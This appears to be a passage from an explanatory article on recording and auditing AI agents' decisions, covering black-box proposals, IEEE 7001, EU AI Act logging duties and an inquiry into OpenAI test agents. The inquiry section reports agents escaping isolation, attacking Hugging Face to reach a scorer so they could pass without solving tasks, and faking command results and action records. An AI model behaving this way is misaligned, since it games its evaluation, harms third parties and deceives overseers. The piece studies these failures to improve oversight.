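Flight recorders are the model for many proposals of this kind. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that they first appeared in larger aircraft in 1958 and that modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and other autonomous systems need an equivalent that records internal status as well as sensor readings. They considered it critical for finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

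*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot with a separate component that applies written rules, because the recorder can store each rule as the component applies it. An LLM agent has no such component, so a recorder would mostly store text that the model produced.

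The 2022 paper includes a draft standard for these recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect what the robot does. The draft has one optional field for a decision and its reason. Each record carries a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but won't stop a determined forger. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so on a long job the reasons for the original plan would be lost first.

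The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a broader standard on transparency, IEEE 7001, in 2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets levels of transparency for five groups of people, including users and accident investigators. The levels for investigators build on one another. In the simplified version for robots that the paper gives, they would apply to the migration roughly as follows:

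| Level | What the draft asks of a robot | Rough equivalent in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of its surroundings before and during an accident | A video of the agent's screen |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor readings, users' commands and movements | Every result, instruction and command |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions | Each subgoal and each new plan |
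| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Triggers, and why the agent rejected other options |
| 5 | Tools for viewing the log | A task tree with all its versions |

A system complies with the draft IEEE 7001 standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a claim of compliance means very little unless the levels are given too. In a worked example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners chooses level 3 for investigators and considers level 4 unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose agent that writes its own plans needs level 4. Winfield and colleagues note that level 4 requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface doesn't usually provide. Companies that use a language model over the internet have the same difficulty.

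IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that driverless cars had only simple event data recorders, which stop at level 2 because they showed investigators what went wrong but not why. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires somewhat more. The recorder must log when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over, with the cause of that request chosen from a fixed list, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or an absent driver. These coded revision triggers are less informative than a sentence of explanation, but the car's designers can test each code in advance.

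### What EU law requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with these matters, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and that organisation must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

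Article 13 requires instructions that enable the organisation using the system to interpret its output and, where relevant, to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

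None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the second is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the original proposal, lists Articles 12, 13 and 14 among those whose dates would move. *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), a developer's blog post from before the final vote, expected the logging requirements themselves to stay the same.

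These texts differ in how much of a plan they require someone to record:

| Text | Subgoals | Trade-offs | Reasons for changing a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though a change that creates a risk may be an event to log |
| IEEE 7001, draft levels for investigators | From level 3, as high-level decisions | From level 4, if they are among the reasons | From level 4 |
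| Draft standard for the ethical black box | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not required | Not required | The coded cause of a request to take over |

The AI Act prescribes specific log fields for one type of system, those that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act has no similar list for plans and instead sets general purposes for logging. Technical standards that support the Act may be more specific.

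A shop that moves its own database is almost certainly outside the high-risk category, so these articles wouldn't require it to keep entry 57. Even if they did, the shop could delete the entry after six months, possibly before anyone noticed the missing order.

### An inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The fullest audit of this kind so far concerns an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Hundreds of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers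 what the agents did and why.

The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with each agent's actions and full chain of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

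The chains of thought changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published a week after OpenAI first reported the attack, described it as an attempt to steal solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass without solving their tasks, many of which were impossible. Auditors probably could not have distinguished these aims using only a log of commands, because either would have led to the same break-in.

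The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. These two reasons were often hard to tell apart. Another AI model assigned all the labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer is therefore more reliable than the split between main reasons.

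The stated reasons have some support beyond the labels. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and they tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Agents that expected an auditor to read their reasoning might write differently.

Other doubts came from the records themselves:

- **Times.** The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators reconstructed those times and tested their method against 20 exact ones.
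- **False results.** At least 96 transcripts contained results that an agent had faked, so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests. They couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- **Later edits.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't exclude it.
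- **The missing model.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so they couldn't question it or replay its decisions.

Linking the log entries by hash and sending fingerprints elsewhere each hour would have shown whether the log was edited later. It would not have exposed the faked results, because the log would have preserved the false entry. Only a record from the machine that ran the real command could have exposed them. The agents began to sign some of their messages cryptographically after one had accidentally posed as another, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

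The investigators also had to trust AI assistants with most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The assistants were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change that had a misleading label, but didn't make it clear that the label was deceptive. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

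### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Reading records costs more than storing them. The inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went towards analysing the messages and repeating searches. A migration of 127 steps is a much smaller job, and a person could probably check its few plan versions and one irreversible action in an afternoon. Companies can keep full records and closely read only those from serious incidents and random samples.

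Full records also collect personal data. If the log includes the contents of the orders table, it becomes a second customer database with weaker protection. For most checks, counts and fingerprints are enough. If an auditor may need the data itself, the company can store it separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. It can then delete a customer's data on request without breaking the chain. A fingerprint of something short, such as a phone number, is easy to reverse by trying every possibility, so the program should add a secret random value before computing the fingerprint.

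A log can also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts but allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their public report, and it could remove any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise because the auditor sees more than the public and can say whether the difference matters, though readers still have to trust the auditor's judgment.

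How much that word is worth depends on who does the auditing:

| Auditor | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague from another department | Approvals, commands and the company's own systems | Has the same employer as the manager, and can't examine the model |
| The model's developer | The full chain of thought and the network's internal activity | Judges its own product |
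| An outside firm or research group | Whatever the company and the developer agree to show | May need their goodwill to be invited again |
| A public agency with legal powers | Whatever the law allows it to demand | Exists only where legislators have created it |

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the third weakness. They write that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and their remit excluded its safeguards and its own investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the United States, imposed by law if necessary.

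According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them.

A colleague from the finance department could do most of the audit of the missing order, using the payment company's records and the logs of both servers. To find out why the agent had judged a count to be sufficient, the colleague would need the developer's help. The company would be more likely to get that help if its contract already required the developer to keep the model and the full reasoning for an agreed period.
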